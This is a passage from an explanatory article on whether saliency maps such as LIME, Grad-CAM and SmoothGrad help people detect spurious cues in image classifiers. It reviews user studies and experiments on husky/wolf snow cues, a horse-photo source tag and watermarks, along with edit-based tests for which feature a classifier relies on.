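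For larger changes, one can make the change and run the classifier. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how many runs it takes to find out whether an output responds to an input, provided that the output can't change faster than a known rate L. To detect a response of size ε when the input moves by up to δ, n randomly chosen test values succeed with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))^n

and never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, a response of 0.01 and changes of up to 0.05, each run has a 40% chance of finding the response, so five runs find it with a probability of 92%. For ten pixels that may change in any combination, the number of runs rises to roughly 20,000, and it grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

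Nobody could test every possible change to a photograph in this way, but one run is enough to test a specific change, such as whether the network still predicts "electric guitar" when a grey patch covers the fretboard.

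## Whether the maps help people understand a classifier

Rerunning a classifier on an edited photograph can test for a suspected flaw, but someone has to suspect the flaw first. Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME's maps could help people do this by deliberately training a bad classifier and checking whether people noticed what was wrong with it.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

The 20 training photographs were chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier was a logistic regression, a simple linear model, fitted to the output of an early layer of Inception. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the image, regardless of what the animal looked like.

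The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions, eight of them correct. The classifier had mislabeled a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME maps and answered the questions again.

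| | Before the maps | After the maps |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but it's hard to tell how much of it the maps caused. Every student answered twice in the same order, so the second answers also benefited from a second look at the photographs. Students may also have taken the repeated question as a hint that their first answer was incomplete. No control group looked at the photographs twice without maps, or with maps from another source.

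The cue was also easy to notice. Snow fills a large area that anyone can name, and the classifier's two mistakes already suggested it, which is probably why 12 students had thought of it before they saw a map. Because the study included only a flawed classifier, it can't show whether the maps would also have made people distrust a reliable one.

### The same test with control groups

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, repeated the experiment with a similar set of huskies and wolves, but measured understanding instead of trust. In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs with the classifier's predictions and maps, then predicted its answers for seven new photographs without maps. The classifier misclassified half of the photographs, so recognising the animal did not help.

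Each participant saw at most one kind of map. One comparison group saw no maps, and another saw maps of the areas most likely to catch the eye, which do not depend on the classifier.

The team ran the same procedure on two other tasks. One used leaves from two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape, and the other used kit foxes and red foxes, which an ImageNet network often confused. The 1,150 participants were online workers, and each task had about 240 after screening. The table gives accuracy, combined over the three rounds, relative to the group without maps, so 1.20 means 20% higher.

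| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye-catching areas (control) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |

On the husky and wolf images, people predicted the classifier's answers significantly better with Grad-CAM, occlusion or SmoothGrad maps than without maps. By the last round, the Grad-CAM group predicted 84.1% of the answers correctly, compared with 62.9% for the group without maps. This supports the 2016 finding and adds controls that the earlier study lacked, though Colin and colleagues did not test LIME itself.

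Only the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients produced significant improvements on the leaves. A coarse map can show a snowy background, but veins and leaf edges need finer detail, which may be why the plain gradient did so much better here. No method helped on the foxes. Occlusion, the only perturbation method in the study, was second best on the first task and unremarkable on the other two, so the results don't favour either family.

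Deletion scores were a poor guide to which maps helped. Some of the least useful maps were among the best by that measure.

### A photographer's tag

Maps have also led researchers to faults that nobody had planted. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues examined a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs. For some horse photographs, relevance propagation highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a source tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had one. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the images came from an automatic crawl of Flickr, where pictures of horses very often carried a copyright mark.

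Lapuschkin and colleagues then tested the suspicion by editing photographs. Cutting the tag out of horse photographs significantly weakened the "horse" prediction, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

This classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older technique that summarises local image features with statistics. The output of a deep network trained on the same photographs barely changed when the tag was removed, and the network's maps highlighted the horse and rider. But the network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that software had added at the borders to make the pictures square. This padding was mostly plain blue in aeroplane pictures. The researchers had looked through maps for all 20 classes without noticing this fault. They found it only after a program grouped similar maps, and confirmed it by changing the padding,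 which strongly affected the network's output.

Newer models can have such faults too. In 2025, researchers at BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, reported them in widely used image models that are trained without labels and serve as the basis for other systems.

The horse story is often told as proof that maps reveal what a classifier has learned. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Feature salience*. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first version, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. Networks trained on the first version learned to rely on the watermark. The chance that they scored a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat was 0.92 on similarly watermarked photographs, but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common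 on both animals.

The maps hardly reflected whether the watermark had been informative during training. Clark and colleagues tried the deconvnet, integrated gradients, a gradient version of SHAP and two rules for relevance propagation. In watermarked test images, all five methods gave the pixels under the watermark about twice the average importance, even for networks that had never seen a watermark in training. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this measure. Whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative during training explained 2% to 3%.

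Brightness accounts for part of the effect. When Clark and colleagues reversed the encoding so that dark pixels had the high values, the watermark lowered the importance its area received under the epsilon rule and gradient SHAP, and in most cases under integrated gradients. One would expect this from methods that multiply a slope by a pixel value.

The experiment used absolute values and did not include LIME or occlusion. The deep network in the 2019 study shows that a tag doesn't always dominate a map. Still, a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the classifier uses it. In the horse case, the map drew attention to the tag, but it took cutting and pasting the tag to prove that the classifier used it.

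### Faults that nobody has mentioned

Someone checking a new classifier doesn't know whether to look for snow, a tag or something else. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of dogs, the predicted breeds, and gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients maps. They then rated their likelihood of recommending the classifier for sale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

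| Median rating | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound classifier | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Classifier that relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Classifier trained on some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With gradient and SmoothGrad maps, participants were clearly warier of the classifier that relied on the background, but their ratings varied widely and some still recommended it. Participants rejected the classifier trained on wrong labels more firmly, mainly because they could see that it named the wrong breeds. Since everyone saw maps, the study can't show how much the maps helped beyond seeing the predictions alone.

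Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) made that comparison in a larger study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. They warned one group that the classifier might rely on a false cue and gave the other group no warning. Some participants saw only predictions. Others also saw the training images that most influenced a prediction, SmoothGrad maps, or the results of TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on a user-defined concept, such as a tag. Participants again gave ratings from 1 to 5.

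| Median rating | Sound, no warning | Sound, warning | Faulty, no warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

SmoothGrad lowered the rating of the faulty classifier from 4 to 3, but 3 is the middle of the scale, so people had become unsure of the classifier without rejecting it. Only those who had a warning and saw TCAV results rated it below the midpoint, and TCAV requires the user to name the suspicious concept in advance.

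The same paper tested gradient methods automatically on X-rays of hands, some with a hospital tag. The maps tended to highlight the tag even for networks that did not rely on it, so a radiologist could easily conclude wrongly that a network did. The maps did worse with a blurred background, which has no distinct object to highlight. Real medical cues can be just as diffuse. Adebayo and colleagues mention a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner.

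*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown false cues. But its evidence comes from automatic scores, so it doesn't show that a person looking at the maps would notice the cues.

### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

In everyday use, people may care less about a classifier's general faults than about whether to believe its answer for the picture in front of them. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, ran 19 small studies of this question with 50 online workers each. Of the four kinds of explanation they tested, only Grad-CAM was an attribution method applied to ordinary networks. The other three came from networks designed to be interpretable.

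In the first task, participants saw one prediction with its Grad-CAM map and judged whether the prediction was correct. For photographs of birds, they accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. For ImageNet photographs, the figures were 70.8% and 55.2%.

In the second task, they saw the maps for four possible classes, with the names hidden, and chose the one they thought was correct. Guessing would give 25% accuracy.

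| Photographs | Network was right | Network was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| ImageNet | 51.2% | 30.0% |

The maps helped people identify a bird mostly when the network had classified it correctly. When the network was wrong, people did about as well as they would have by guessing.

Kim, Meister and colleagues attribute the result of the first task to confirmation bias, the tendency to see evidence for what one already believes. They may be right, but they had no comparison group without maps, because they hid the class names and such a group would have had nothing to judge. People might accept two thirds of wrong predictions even without an explanation.

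The participants liked having explanations. On average, they would choose a classifier without explanations only if it were 6.2% more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk ones. Yet their rating of their own understanding fell from 3.8 to 3.5 out of 5 when they learned how they had done on the task.

### User studies from 2026

Recent user studies often measure how people rate the maps rather than whether they understand the classifier. In *ShapBPT* (2026), participants ranked maps from LIME, Grad-CAM and two Shapley methods by how helpful they seemed, and preferred the paper's own Shapley method. Bhusal and colleagues had 65 graduate students rate gradient maps for sufficiency and trust. But people can prefer a map that misrepresents the classifier, and the HIVE results suggest that trust alone is a poor measure of success.

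Other studies set tasks with right answers. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), participants tried to name an object from a heatmap and a partly masked photograph. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 people from 21 countries looked at maps of pictures with at least two objects and guessed which object each map was for. The first task tests whether a map picks out parts that people recognise, and the second tests whether maps for different classes look different. Someone could do well at both without being able to predict the classifier's next answer or notice that it relies on snow.

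These studies therefore don't overturn the mixed results of 2020 to 2022. Those results may not apply to medicine, however, since the participants judged dogs, foxes, birds and leaves. Adebayo and colleagues suggested in 2020 that their testers may have relied on the predicted labels because they knew something about dogs, and that people might behave differently in an unfamiliar field.

### Where, but not what

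Colin and colleagues suspect that the maps failed on the foxes because they show where to look but not what to look for. If a map highlights an animal's ears, the network might be using their width or how pointed they are. To test this, they used a program that approximates human judgments of similarity to compare the highlighted areas of the two classes. The more alike these areas looked, the less the maps helped, and the highlighted areas of the foxes looked very alike for every method. This makes the explanation plausible, but the evidence comes from three tasks, and the maps failed on only one of them.

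The fretboard in the guitar photograph presents the same difficulty. The network could have responded to its long shape, the strings or the colour of the wood. *Challenges and Prospects in Vision and Language Research* cites evidence that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet favour texture over shape. This might suggest that the network responded to the strings, but a general tendency doesn't show which feature it used in this photograph.

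A map can correctly show which part of an image affects a classifier's output and still mislead people about which feature the classifier uses there. Re Depaolini and Hasson trained networks to predict authenticity ratings, but those built on the VGG design mainly tracked image quality. A bright patch on a face would look the same whether the network was tracking authenticity or image quality. The researchers found the problem by comparing the predictions with people's separate ratings of quality.

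Editing one feature at a time, as Hryniewska and colleagues did with the mole, can distinguish between the possibilities. Suppose the fretboard has only two features that could matter, its strings and its dark wood, and that four classifiers all output 1 for the original photograph. The table shows their outputs after three edits.

| What the classifier needs | Fretboard covered | Strings erased | Wood recoloured |
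|---|---|---|---|
| Strings | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dark wood | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Either one | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Occlusion gives the fretboard full credit in all four cases. The other two edits produce a different pair of outputs for each classifier. The third row shows the toy classifier again, but with both pieces of evidence inside a single patch.

Erasing the strings from a real photograph may leave smudges that affect the network's score. A similar edit to another part of the guitar can serve as a control. If the score falls just as far, the smudges probably caused the drop.

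*ConEx* (2026) attaches concepts to the map to try to show what the classifier is responding to. In one of its user studies, participants saw an image with a highlighted concept and looked for the best match among five candidates. This tests whether people recognise the concept, but testing whether the classifier relies on it still requires changing the image.

In their 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues used a score that extends the test with the pasted horse tag to many photographs. They took images without the suspected cue that the classifier did not assign to class j, added the cue, and ran the classifier again:

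score = images now assigned to class j / all images tested

They counted a classifier as relying on the cue if the score was above 0.85, and as sound if the score was below 0.1 for every cue and class they tested.

For the guitar, one could take 100 photographs of acoustic guitars that the network labels correctly and darken the fretboards to match those of electric guitars. If 90 of the labels change to "electric guitar", the score is 0.9 and the fretboard's colour is usually enough to cause the mistake. If only five change, the colour rarely causes it on its own, even if the map highlights the fretboard strongly.
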